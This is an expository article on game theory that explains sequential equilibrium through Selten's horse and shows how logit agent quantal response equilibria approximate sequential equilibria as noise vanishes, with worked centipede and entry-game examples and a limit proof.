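# Approximating sequential equilibria with agent quantal response equilibria

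## What a sequential equilibrium is and why it is hard to compute

In game theory, a sequential equilibrium is a prediction of how rational players will behave in a game that unfolds move by move, where some players may not see what others have done. It consists of a plan for every player and beliefs about what has happened so far. It covers every situation in which someone might have to move, including those that never arise if everyone follows the plan. The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson defined the concept in *Sequential Equilibria* (1982). They required each decision to be the best one for the rest of the game, given what the player believes at that point.

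Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, count sequential equilibrium among the most common solution concepts for games of this kind. A solution concept is a rule that picks out which ways of playing are reasonable. Economists have used sequential equilibrium to study lending, private antitrust enforcement and banking.

Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, know of very few methods that compute a sequential equilibrium directly. One of these methods approximates the equilibrium by starting from a model in which players make mistakes and following their behaviour as the mistakes shrink to zero. The reason for starting with mistakes lies in the definition of sequential equilibrium, as a small game shows.

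### Selten's horse

A game tree shows every way a game can go. It starts at one point, branches at each move and ends in payoffs. Selten's horse, named after the economist Reinhard Selten and the rough shape of its diagram, is a tree with three players and five endings. Player 1 first chooses D or C. After C, player 2 chooses c, which ends the game, or d. If player 1 chooses D or player 2 chooses d, player 3 then chooses L or R.

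| Course of play | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, L | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D, R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, c | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, d, L | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C, d, R | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Player 3 does not know whether player 1 chose D, or player 1 chose C and player 2 then chose d. Those two points of the tree form a single information set, which is a group of points that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. Player 3 would like to choose L after D, and R after C and then d, but must make the same choice at both points. Players 1 and 2 always know where they are in the tree, so each of their information sets contains only one point.

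Kreps and Wilson's concept applies to finite games with perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. In Cao and Dang's definition, a player's record at a point in the tree lists the player's information sets that play has passed through and the actions the player took there, in order. Perfect recall holds if each player's record is the same at all points in any one of that player's information sets. The horse satisfies this condition because no player moves twice.

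A behaviour strategy assigns a probability to each action available at each of a player's information sets. A strategy profile is a set of strategies, one for each player. In the horse, three numbers describe a profile: x, the probability that player 1 chooses D; y, the probability that player 2 chooses d; and z, the probability that player 3 chooses L. A profile without randomness can be written as a list of actions, so (D, c, L) means x = 1, y = 0, z = 1.

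### A Nash equilibrium with a bad plan in it

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. The profile (D, c, L) is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 gets 3 from D but would get only 1 from C, because player 2 would respond with c. Given that player 1 plays D, player 3 gets 2 from L and would get 0 from R. Player 2 never gets to move, so switching player 2's strategy would not change anyone's payoff.

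Yet player 2's plan is a poor one. If player 1 did choose C, player 2 would get 1 from c and 4 from d, given that player 3 is going to choose L, and so would choose d. Player 1 ought to foresee this and prefer C, which would then lead to 4, to D, which leads to 3. The profile is a Nash equilibrium only because player 2 never has to carry out the plan that keeps player 1 at D. Halpern and Pass give cases like this, where an equilibrium depends on a threat that nobody would carry out, as a reason to care about what happens off the equilibrium path, that is, at points that play never reaches.

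An older remedy, subgame perfection, requires a profile to be a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, where a subgame is a part of the tree that could stand as a game by itself. The horse has no subgame apart from the whole game. The part that begins with player 2's move does not qualify, because it contains only one of the two nodes in player 3's information set. Every Nash equilibrium of the horse, including (D, c, L), is therefore subgame perfect.

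Ruling it out requires asking what each player would do at every information set, including those that play never reaches. The answer for player 2 depends only on the other players' strategies, while the answer for player 3 depends on a belief about which node has been reached.

### Assessments and the two conditions on them

Let μ be the probability that player 3, when called on to move, assigns to player 1's having chosen D. The conditional payoff of an action is its expected payoff given that play has reached the information set. In the horse the conditional payoffs are:

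- for player 1, 3z from D and (1 − y) + 4yz from C;
- for player 2, 4z from d and 1 from c;
- for player 3, 2μ from L and 1 − μ from R.

Player 3 therefore prefers L when μ is above 1/3, prefers R when it is below 1/3, and is indifferent when it equals 1/3.

Kreps and Wilson study assessments, each of which combines a behaviour strategy profile with a belief at every information set. A belief assigns a probability to each point in the set. Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, describes strategies as players' expectations about future moves and beliefs as their opinions about past moves. A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that meets two conditions.

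Sequential rationality requires that, at every information set, the player who moves there has no other strategy with a higher expected payoff from that point on, given the beliefs there and the other players' strategies. Checking this directly means comparing whole plans, since a player may move again later. Cao and Dang prove that for consistent assessments, each information set can be checked separately. It is enough that an action has probability zero whenever another action at the same information set has a higher conditional payoff. In the horse, the two versions coincide because each player moves at most once. The profile (D, c, L) fails at player 2's information set, where c has probability one and gives player 2 a payoff of 1, while d would give 4.

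Consistency ties the beliefs to the strategies. Where play reaches an information set with positive probability, Bayes' rule settles the matter: the belief in a point is the probability that play reaches that point, divided by the probability that play reaches the information set at all. For player 3 the formula is

μ = x / (x + (1 − x)y).

If player 1 always chooses D, μ is 1. If player 1 always chooses C and player 2 always chooses d, μ is 0. But if player 1 always chooses C and player 2 always chooses c, x and y are both zero, so the formula gives 0/0 and Bayes' rule does not determine μ.

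Kreps and Wilson handled such profiles by treating them as limits of totally mixed profiles, which give every action a positive probability. Under a totally mixed profile, play reaches every information set with positive probability, so Bayes' rule gives a belief at each one. An assessment is consistent if it is the limit of a sequence of totally mixed profiles, each paired with the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives it.

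For example, take the profile (C, c, R) and let ε be a small number that goes to zero. If x and y both equal ε, the formula gives a belief that goes to 1/2. If x is ε and y is 2ε/(1 − ε), the belief is 1/3 for every ε. If x is ε² and y is ε, the belief goes to 0. All three sequences converge to the same strategies, but the limiting belief depends on how fast one mistake becomes rare compared with the other. Adjusting the two speeds can produce any belief between 0 and 1.

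So consistency hardly restricts player 3's beliefs in this case, but it restricts beliefs more in larger trees. Bonanno discusses a tree in which the strategies avoid an action b, and the player who would move after b plans to choose d with certainty instead of e. A later information set contains both b followed by d and b followed by e. A belief that puts weight on the point after e is inconsistent, even though play never reaches that point. In any sequence that converges to these strategies, the probability of d approaches one and the probability of e approaches zero, so the point after e becomes infinitely less likely than the point after d. A player may be free to decide why the unexpected b happened, but must still expect the others to follow their strategies afterwards.

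Consistency does not depend on payoffs, so a consistent assessment can still include a suboptimal action. For example, (C, c, R) with a belief of 1/2 is consistent, but at that belief player 3 gets 1 from L and only 1/2 from R. A sequential equilibrium must be both consistent and sequentially rational.

### All the sequential equilibria of the horse

The conditional payoffs are enough to find every sequential equilibrium by hand. Player 2 gets 4z from d and 1 from c, where z is the probability that player 3 chooses L, so player 2 prefers d if z is above 1/4 and c if it is below.

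Suppose z is above 1/4. Player 2 then chooses d. Player 1 gets 4z from C and 3z from D, so player 1 chooses C. Play reaches player 3 through C and d with certainty, so μ is zero and player 3 chooses R. But then z is zero, which contradicts the assumption.

If z is below 1/4, player 2 chooses c. Player 1 gets 1 from C and less than 3/4 from D, so player 1 chooses C. Player 3 then never moves, and any belief is consistent, as the sequences above show. Player 3's strategy is either to choose R for certain, which is sequentially rational if μ is at most 1/3, or to randomise, which is sequentially rational only if μ is exactly 1/3.

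The remaining case is z = 1/4, where player 2 is indifferent between c and d. Player 1 gets 1 from C whatever player 2 does, and 3/4 from D, so player 1 chooses C. Because player 3 is randomising, μ must be 1/3. But if player 2 chose d with positive probability, play would reach player 3 only through C and d, and μ would be 0. Player 2 therefore chooses c with probability 1.

This agrees with the full list that Cao and Dang derive by their own method. The sequential equilibria of Selten's horse are

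- (C, c, R), with a belief in D below 1/3; and
- C and c for certain, with L at most a quarter of the time, and a belief in D of exactly 1/3.

The game has infinitely many sequential equilibria. On a graph with the belief μ along one axis and the probability z that player 3 chooses L along the other, they form two line segments that meet in a corner at μ = 1/3, z = 0. In all of them, player 1 chooses C, player 2 chooses c, and everybody gets 1. They differ only in what player 3 believes and would do if called on to move. Kreps and Wilson studied the shape of such sets in general in their original work on sequential equilibrium.

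### From definition to computation

Cao and Dang describe how to find all sequential equilibria directly from the definition. One first computes every Nash equilibrium. For each one, one then looks for beliefs and a sequence of totally mixed profiles that makes those beliefs consistent, and checks sequential rationality.

Sequential equilibria are awkward to compute even in Selten's horse, a small three-player game. Its Nash equilibria form two infinite families. In the first, player 1 chooses D, player 3 chooses L, and player 2 would choose c at least a third of the time, so player 1 doesn't gain by switching to C. In the second, players 1 and 2 choose C and c, and player 3 would choose L at most a quarter of the time. The last step eliminates the whole first family, because player 2 would choose c with positive probability even though d gives four times the payoff. In the second family,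 Bayes' rule doesn't determine player 3's belief, so showing that a belief is consistent requires finding a sequence of fully mixed strategies that converges to the equilibrium and whose beliefs converge to that belief.

Finding such a sequence is hard because the definition requires one to exist but provides no method for constructing it. In the horse game, a person can see the answer because only one belief is in question and it depends on only two small probabilities. In a larger game, beliefs depend on products of small probabilities. Suppose a player could be at either of two points, one reached through a single mistake of probability s and the other through two mistakes of probabilities t and u. The player's belief depends on how s compares with tu. If all three probabilities equal ε, the belief in the single mistake goes to 1 as ε goes to 0. If s is ε² and the others are ε, it stays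 at 1/2. We can't choose t for this information set alone, because it may also affect another player's belief elsewhere in the tree, and the same sequence must produce every belief in the game.

A computer also cannot check consistency by trying sequences, because there are infinitely many of them, each is itself infinite, and one failed attempt does not show that another would fail. Kreps and Wilson proposed a labelling procedure that makes consistency easier to check, but Cao and Dang still regard the check as computationally challenging. Every finite game with perfect recall has a sequential equilibrium, but Kreps and Wilson proved this indirectly, from the existence of Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept. Such a proof does not provide a practical procedure for finding a sequential equilibrium.

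Kreps and Wilson were not happy with consistency either. In a remark that Bonanno quotes, they called their definition "not completely intuitive on its own", and they left open what the right definition should be. They tried to support it with a more natural idea, structural consistency, under which a player who reaches an unexpected information set can explain it by some alternative strategy profile that would have led there. Bonanno recounts that Kreps and Ramey later showed that this argument was mistaken and gave a game in which every sequential equilibrium violates structural consistency.

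One response is to replace consistency with a simpler condition. The crudest option keeps Bayes' rule at the information sets that play reaches and allows any belief elsewhere. Bonanno points out that this is too permissive, since the resulting equilibria need not even be subgame perfect. Bonanno's proposal ranks the possible courses of play by plausibility. This is much easier to check than consistency, but in general it also admits assessments that are not sequential equilibria, so finding a sequential equilibrium in Kreps and Wilson's sense still requires the sequence in their definition of consistency.

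A model of noisy choice can supply it. If every player chooses every action with positive probability, the profile is totally mixed, and Bayes' rule determines every belief. Reducing the noise step by step then produces the kind of profiles that consistency requires. But the noise cannot be arbitrary. In the horse, equal mistakes by players 1 and 2 led to a belief of 1/2, at which player 3 would abandon R. Players must make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff, and the payoffs must take everyone else's mistakes into account. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built a model with these properties, the agent quantal response equilibrium.

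## How the agent quantal response equilibrium adds noise to every decision

Psychologists modeled payoff-sensitive mistakes before game theorists did. In some of their experiments, people judged which of two lights was brighter. They were rarely wrong when one light was much brighter, but they answered almost at random when the two were nearly equal. One explanation is that a person perceives each light's true intensity plus a random error and picks the light that seems brighter. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) starts from this idea, which economists apply to payoffs.

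### One noisy decision

Suppose that action a gives a player the payoff u(a). The player chooses the action with the highest value of u(a) + e(a)/λ, where e(a) is a random error, drawn separately for each action. The number λ is the precision: the larger it is, the less the errors count. If the errors are independent and all follow the extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing a is

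P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)),

where exp(x) means e to the power x and the sum runs over every available action b, including a. This is the logit formula. Any rule that turns payoffs into choice probabilities in this way is a quantal response, in contrast to a best response, which puts all the probability on the actions with the highest payoff.

Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another gives P(a)/P(b) = exp(λ(u(a) − u(b))). The relative odds of two actions therefore depend only on λ and on the difference between their payoffs. With two actions, the worse one has these probabilities:

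| λ | Worse action costs 1 | Worse action costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0000003 |

At λ = 0, the player ignores payoffs and chooses uniformly at random. As λ grows, every inferior action becomes rare, and far worse actions become rare much faster than slightly worse ones. Equally good actions are equally likely at every λ.

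The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a simpler rule that makes each probability proportional to the payoff itself. The logit formula avoids two problems with this rule that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) point out in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*. Luce's rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and adding the same amount to every payoff changes the probabilities even though the decision is still the same.

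The assumption that the errors are independent and follow the same distribution limits the behaviour the model can produce. Suppose instead that two actions have payoffs 1 and 2, the error on the better one is always 0, and the error on the worse one is 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 otherwise. Both errors average zero, yet at λ = 1 the player picks the worse action 90 percent of the time. The economists Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed that with this much freedom in the errors, the model can reproduce any pattern of behaviour. This is a serious problem for testing the theory on data, but it matters less for computing equilibria, because the logit formula fixes the distribution of errors in advance.

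### Players who respond to each other's noise

In a game, the payoff of an action depends on what the other players do, and they make mistakes too. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) accounts for these mistakes in the normal form of a game, where each player picks a complete plan at the start without seeing what the others pick. It defines a quantal response equilibrium as a profile in which each player's probabilities are the quantal response to the expected payoffs that the other players' probabilities produce.

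Goeree and colleagues illustrate this in their 2018 primer with a lopsided version of matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom, Column chooses Left or Right, and the first number in each cell is Row's payoff:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Let t be the probability of Top and r the probability of Right. Row gains 9 − 10r by choosing Top instead of Bottom, and Column gains 2t − 1 by choosing Right instead of Left. The logit equilibrium conditions are

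t = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(9 − 10r))) and r = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2t − 1))).

Each unknown appears in the other's equation, so the two equations must be solved together. The solution is t = 0.89 and r = 0.69 at λ = 1, and t = 0.61 and r = 0.90 at λ = 10. The only Nash equilibrium has t = 0.5 and r = 0.9. Row therefore chooses Top half the time both when choice is completely random and when it is free of noise, but more often in between. Noise does more than add random error around the Nash equilibrium, because Column's mistakes change Row's expected payoffs, and Row's response changes Column's in turn.

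McKelvey and Palfrey showed that a quantal response equilibrium always exists. The responses vary continuously with the profile, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from the set of mixed profiles to itself leaves some profile unchanged. They also showed that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes.

Selten's horse showed that a Nash equilibrium is too weak a target here, and in that game the normal-form model can converge to an equilibrium that is not sequential. At λ = 20 the horse has a normal-form quantal response equilibrium in which player 1 chooses D with probability 0.99995, player 3 almost certainly chooses L, and player 2 splits about evenly between c and d. If player 2 did get to move, d would give a payoff 3 higher than c. But player 2 picks a plan before the game starts, when the chance of moving at all is about 1 in 20,000. Planning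 d instead of c therefore raises player 2's expected payoff by only about 0.00014, which is too little to influence a noisy choice even at this precision. As λ rises further, equilibria of this kind converge to D, L and an even split between c and d, which is one of the Nash equilibria that sequential rationality rules out.

### A separate agent at every information set

In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1998) moved the noise from plans to individual decisions. They modeled each player as a set of agents, one for each information set. A player's agents all have the same payoffs, but each makes its own errors. Each agent responds to conditional payoffs, which are calculated given that play has reached its information set. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* that these payoffs, unlike those calculated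 before the game, do not shrink as the probability of reaching the information set falls.

In a logit agent quantal response equilibrium, or AQRE, the probability of action a at information set h is

p(a | h) = exp(λv(a, p)) / Σ exp(λv(b, p)).

Here p is the behaviour strategy profile, λ is the precision, and the sum runs over every action b available at h. v(a, p) is the conditional payoff of a when everyone follows p afterwards. If h contains several points of the tree, v(a, p) is an average over them, weighted by the beliefs obtained from p by Bayes' rule. The equation must hold for every action at every information set, with the same p on both sides.

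In the horse, player 2's agent now compares 4z from d with 1 from c, however unlikely its move is to be reached. With z close to 1 and λ = 20, it plays c with a probability of about exp(−60). Player 1 can then expect nearly 4 from C and only 3 from D, so the profile in which player 1 stays with D isn't an AQRE. No player in the horse moves twice, so using separate agents makes no difference in this game, and the profile is ruled out only because player 2's payoffs are conditioned on the move being reached.

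Dividing a player into agents matters when the player moves more than once. The assumption that everyone follows p afterwards includes the player's own later agents, so a player deciding now takes their noise as given and can't commit to being more careful later. The centipede game shows the effect. Two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing sum, which ends the game, or passing. Goeree and colleagues describe a four-move version in which taking at each successive move pays players 1 and 2, in cents, (40, 10), (20, 80), (160, 40) and (80, 320). If player 2 passes at the last move, they get (640, 160).

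Because everyone sees every move, one can find the AQRE by working backwards. Take λ = 0.01. At the fourth move player 2 compares 320 with 160 and takes with probability 0.83. At the third, player 1 gets 160 by taking and can expect 174 by passing, because player 2 might pass and leave player 1 with 640. Passing is slightly better, but player 1's agent still takes with probability 0.46. When player 1 considers the first move, reaching the third is therefore worth about 168, the average that this noisy agent will earn there, rather than 174. Carrying on in the same way gives the whole equilibrium, and repeating the calculation gives it for other values of λ:

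| λ | First move | Second move | Third move | Fourth move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.9997 | 0.9999999 |

The entries are probabilities of taking. In the game's only sequential equilibrium, both players take whenever they can. The AQRE approaches this equilibrium as precision rises, but not steadily. At low precision, the early movers pass more than half the time because noise in later decisions makes passing worthwhile.

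Working backwards also shows that a game in which everyone sees every move has exactly one AQRE for each λ. With hidden moves, the equations become circular. In the horse, player 3's payoffs depend on the belief μ, which depends on the choices of players 1 and 2, which in turn depend on player 3's choice. The equations must then be solved together, and they may have several solutions for some values of λ.

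An agent quantal response equilibrium always exists. Suppose that each player's payoffs differ by at most M and that each information set has at most n actions. The conditional payoffs of two actions at the same information set then differ by at most M, so the logit formula gives every action a probability of at least 1/(1 + (n − 1)exp(λM)). When every action has at least this probability, play reaches every information set with positive probability, so the conditional payoffs vary continuously with the profile. The logit formula therefore maps the set of such profiles continuously into itself, and Brouwer's theorem again gives a fixed point.

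The same minimum makes every AQRE at finite λ totally mixed, so a series of AQREs with rising λ can provide the sequence that consistency requires. The limit of this series is a sequential equilibrium, and *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria* (Turocy, 2010) bases its method on this fact.

### The units of precision

The logit formula multiplies each payoff by the precision λ, and the product must be a pure number. Precision is therefore measured in inverse units of payoff, as Bland and Turocy (2024) stress in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*. In the centipede game, λ = 0.01 with payoffs in cents is the same as λ = 1 with payoffs in dollars. Multiplying every payoff in a game by a positive number K and dividing λ by K changes nobody's behaviour. Adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs also leaves behaviour unchanged,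 because choice probabilities depend only on payoff differences.

How large λ must be for play to be nearly precise therefore depends on the smallest payoff differences that matter in the game. At λ = 5, a mistake that lowers the payoff by 3 practically never happens, but one that lowers it by 0.01 happens 49 percent of the time.

Multiplying only one player's payoffs has a different effect from changing λ, because all players share the same λ. If all of Column's payoffs in the matching pennies game are ten times as large, the equilibrium at λ = 1 moves to t = 0.59 and r = 0.86. In the original game, r reaches 0.86 only when λ is about 3.3, and t is then 0.78, so no value of λ produces the same pair. The Nash equilibrium does not change when Column's payoffs are multiplied.

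This is awkward in theory because standard game theory lets each player's payoffs have their own arbitrary scale, so one unit for Row need not be comparable to one unit for Column. The logit model treats them as comparable. In an experiment that pays everyone in dollars, dollars provide a natural common scale, at least if people care about them to a similar degree. In an abstract game, whoever writes down the payoffs chooses the scale, perhaps without noticing, and that choice affects the AQREs at every positive λ.

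### Why the shape of the tree matters

How someone draws the game tree can also affect the choice probabilities. Suppose that a player chooses among three options, A, B and C, which all pay the same. At a single node, the logit formula gives each option probability 1/3. If the player instead chooses first between "A" and "not A", and then between B and C after "not A", the two actions at the first node have equal conditional payoffs. The player then picks A with probability 1/2, and B and C with probability 1/4 each. Raising λ doesn't remove this difference, because λ has no effect on a choice between actions with equal payoffs. Both results are optimal in this example.

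The difference arises because the first agent values "not A" at the average payoff of what will follow, which is the same as the payoff of A. At a single node, B and C each get a separate random error, so there are two chances for an option to look better than A. To reproduce the single-node probabilities, the first agent would have to value "not A" at (1/λ) ln(exp(λu(B)) + exp(λu(C))). When B and C have the same payoff, this value is that payoff plus (ln 2)/λ for having two options.

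Many game theorists would call the difference an artefact. They hold the invariance principle, which says that two trees that give players the same strategic options should have the same solution, so splitting one choice into two steps should not change it. In *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019) criticise quantal response equilibrium for behaving pathologically even with a single player. In their example, taken from transport research, a traveller likes a car, a red bus and a blue bus equally well. The logit formula gives each option probability 1/3, but the colour of a bus shouldn't matter, so one would expect the traveller to choose the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time.

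They object to the single-node answer, and the two-step tree gives exactly the probabilities they want. If A is a car and B and C are buses of different colours, it makes sense to choose between car and bus first. If B and C are as different from each other as they are from A, 1/3 each seems more natural. The example is a good argument against relying blindly on the logit formula, but it doesn't show that splitting a choice should have no effect.

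McKelvey and Palfrey noted in their 1998 paper that the AQRE violates the invariance principle "in systematic ways" and treated this as a prediction that experiments could test and, in some cases, had already confirmed. Hu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a centipede game with six moves. When subjects play it move by move, random choice ends the game at the first move with probability 1/2. When they choose a plan in advance, the first mover can plan to take at the first, second or third opportunity, or never. Random choice among these four plans ends the game at the first move with probability only 1/4. A theory that respects invariance has to predict the same play in both versions, whereas the AQRE gives a reason to expect a difference and predicts its direction.

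Someone who only wants to compute a sequential equilibrium does not need to know whether people really behave like this, but the result can depend on how the game tree is drawn. Two analysts who divide the same choice into different steps may get different AQREs at every λ, and may end up at different equilibria.

### Versions with more than one precision

To fix this, Ling and colleagues propose a nested logit model, which groups similar options. In the example with three equally good options, if B and C form a group with a parameter s between 0 and 1, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + 2^s). This is 1/3 when s = 1, as at the single node, and approaches 1/2 as s approaches 0, as in the two-step tree. The modeller can set how similar B and C are, or estimate it from data, without redrawing the tree.

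Their equilibrium version also gives each information set its own noise parameter, so a player can be more careful at one stage of a game than at another. They define it only for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss and the equilibrium is unique, so it can't replace the AQRE in a game like the horse.

A more modest change is to let precision differ between players, as Goeree and colleagues do in their 2005 paper by giving each player a separate error rate. Giving player i twice the precision of everyone else has the same effect as doubling player i's payoffs, so separate error rates make explicit the choice of payoff scale that is implicit in a common λ. Other economists also let players misjudge their opponents' precision.

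A model with more parameters fits data more easily, which is one reason for caution about giving each player a separate λ. In matching pennies, the equilibria for all values of a single λ form a curve, while separate values for Row and Column let them spread over an area. Goeree and colleagues prefer a common λ in their 2018 primer because experimenters assign the roles at random and have no reason to expect one group to be more careful. A single λ also simplifies computation, since a program has only one number to increase. Players can still differ by a fixed ratio. If one player is always twice as precise as another, a single number still controls all the noise in the game.

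## Why the limit of vanishing noise is a sequential equilibrium

At any finite precision an AQRE is totally mixed, so Bayes' rule gives a belief at every information set. Take a finite game with perfect recall and a sequence of precisions λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, ... that goes to infinity. For each λₖ, choose a logit AQRE pₖ and let μₖ be its Bayes beliefs. The limit theorem is:

If the assessments (pₖ, μₖ) converge to an assessment (p*, μ*), then (p*, μ*) is a sequential equilibrium.

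Turocy states in one sentence that the limit of any convergent sequence of AQREs is a sequential equilibrium, leaving implicit that the precision λ goes to infinity. That condition matters because if λ approached 1 instead, the limit would be an AQRE at λ = 1, where players still make mistakes.

The beliefs must converge as well as the strategies. In a game like the horse, players 1 and 2 could make mistakes less and less often while the ratio of D to d kept switching between 1 to 1 and 1 to 10. The strategies would converge, but player 3's belief in D would keep alternating between 1/2 and 1/11.

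### Consistent beliefs and a convergent sequence

Consistency is easy to prove because the AQREs are the totally mixed sequence it requires. Any assessment they converge to is therefore consistent.

An AQRE exists at every λ, so we can pick one for each λ = 1, 2, 3, and so on. The strategies and beliefs in each AQRE form a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1, and any infinite sequence of such lists has a convergent subsequence. By the theorem, the limit of that subsequence is a sequential equilibrium, so every finite game with perfect recall has one. This proof does not need trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson used in theirs.

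### Why inferior actions disappear

It remains to show that the limit is sequentially rational. Some information sets may have probability zero at the limit, and Bayes' rule does not define beliefs there. A conditional payoff that depends on the strategies alone can therefore be discontinuous at the limit. In the horse, player 3's payoff from L tends to 1 if x and y go to zero together, but to 0 if x goes to zero much faster.

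The solution is to treat the belief as a separate input. Player 3's payoff from L is 2μ, which is continuous in μ regardless of how μ was derived. In general, the conditional payoff v(a, p, μ) is a sum of products of beliefs, action probabilities and payoffs, so it is continuous everywhere, including at the limit. This is why the theorem uses the limit of the beliefs as well as the limit of the strategies.

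Now suppose that at some information set, action b is better than action a by an amount δ in the limit. By continuity, b is better than a by more than δ/2 from some point in the sequence onwards. The logit formula then gives

p(a)/p(b) = exp(−λ(v(b) − v(a))) ≤ exp(−λδ/2).

The right-hand side goes to zero as λ goes to infinity, and p(b) is at most 1, so p(a) goes to zero too. With δ = 1 and λ = 20, the bound is exp(−10), or about 0.000045. In the limit, players choose only actions with the highest conditional payoff at each information set. McKelvey and Palfrey describe the AQRE as imposing "a statistical version of sequential rationality", which becomes ordinary sequential rationality in this limit.

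The argument uses the logit formula only to show that the probabilities of clearly inferior actions go to zero, so other kinds of payoff-sensitive noise would also work. Goeree and colleagues analyse the centipede game with a power version of Luce's rule, which makes each action's probability proportional to its payoff raised to the power λ. If all payoffs are positive, the probability of a worse action relative to a better one is the ratio of their payoffs raised to the power λ. This ratio is below 1, so the relative probability also goes to zero as λ grows. In their graph of the four-move game, every probability of taking approaches 1, though only the one at the last move rises throughout.

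### From single actions to whole plans

The argument so far shows that no player can gain by changing one action at one information set. Sequential rationality also requires that no player can gain by changing several later actions at once. Cao and Dang call the weaker condition local sequential rationality and the stronger one global sequential rationality, and prove that the two are equivalent for consistent assessments.

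Their proof works backwards through the tree. At an information set after which the player never moves again, a plan consists of a single action, so the two conditions are the same. Now take an earlier information set h, and suppose that the player's strategy is already optimal from each of the player's later information sets onwards. After action a, either the game ends without another move by this player or play reaches one of the player's next information sets. The expected payoff from a is therefore

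E(a) + Σ P(g | h, a) V(g).

Here E(a) is the contribution of the endings at which the player has not moved again, g runs over the player's next information sets, P(g | h, a) is the probability of reaching g from h after a, and V(g) is the expected payoff from g onwards. Only V(g) depends on the player's later choices, and the strategy already maximizes each V(g). The only choice left is the action at h, and the strategy is optimal there because inferior actions have probability zero in the limit. Repeating the argument back to the player's first move proves the result.

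Perfect recall and consistency both enter the formula. With perfect recall, every point in g comes after h and after the same action a, so the player's later plan cannot affect the chance of reaching g. Consistency makes the belief at g agree with the belief at h. For every point x in g,

P(g | h, a) μ(x) = the probability of reaching x from h after a.

Bayes' rule makes this equation true for every totally mixed profile. Both sides are continuous in the strategies and beliefs, so the equation also holds in the limit, even when play never reaches h.

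A one-player example shows what can go wrong without consistency. A hidden coin shows heads with probability 0.9. The player can stop and get 0, or continue and guess the coin, getting 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. Suppose the player plans to stop, but believes that after continuing the coin would certainly show tails, and so would guess tails. That guess is optimal given the belief, and stopping is optimal given the guess, because continuing would bring −0.8 on average. Neither action is worth changing alone, yet continuing and guessing heads would bring 0.8 on average. The belief is inconsistent because the player's decision to continue gives no information about the coin, so under any totally mixed strategy the probability of heads after continuing would still be 0.9.

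Forgetting causes a similar problem. Suppose a player chooses between A and B twice, and forgets the first choice before making the second. The payoff is 1 for choosing A twice, 2 for choosing B twice, and 0 for choosing one of each. Choosing A twice is optimal action by action, since changing either choice alone lowers the payoff to 0, but the player's two agents would do better if both switched to B. Kreps and Wilson's definition does not cover games with this kind of forgetting.

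Hendon and colleagues proved in 1996 that pre-consistency, a condition weaker than consistency, is enough to justify checking actions one at a time. *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (2024) restates their result as the one-shot deviation principle and uses it to replace comparisons of whole plans with local conditions. *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* weakens the requirement further, to updating consistency. Roughly, a player's later beliefs must follow from earlier ones by Bayes' rule wherever the other players' strategies allow it. Updating consistency is necessary and sufficient for the principle to hold for all payoffs. The beliefs of an AQRE satisfy it because they come from a single totally mixed profile.

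### An entry game with two kinds of noise

The proof depends on conditional payoffs, as a game with two moves shows. A firm decides whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it and the incumbent each get a payoff of 2. If it enters, the incumbent can accept the entry, which gives each firm 1, or fight, which gives each 0.

The entrant gets 2 from Out and at most 1 from In, so it stays out whatever it expects the incumbent to do. In the only sequential equilibrium, the entrant chooses Out and the incumbent would choose Accept if entry occurred. But Out combined with any plan for the incumbent is a Nash equilibrium, because the plan doesn't affect the incumbent's payoff when the entrant stays out.

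Let x be the probability of In and q the probability of Accept. In the AQRE, the incumbent compares 1 with 0, given that entry has occurred, so

q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ)).

In the normal-form model, the incumbent chooses a plan before knowing whether entry will occur. Planning Accept instead of Fight raises its expected payoff by only x, so

q = 1/(1 + exp(−λx)).

In both models the entrant expects q from In and 2 from Out, which gives x = 1/(1 + exp(λ(2 − q))). Solving the equations gives:

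| λ | In, AQRE | Accept, AQRE | In, normal form | Accept, normal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.88 | 0.050 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.0065 | 0.993 | 0.0006 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.0000003 | 0.500001 |

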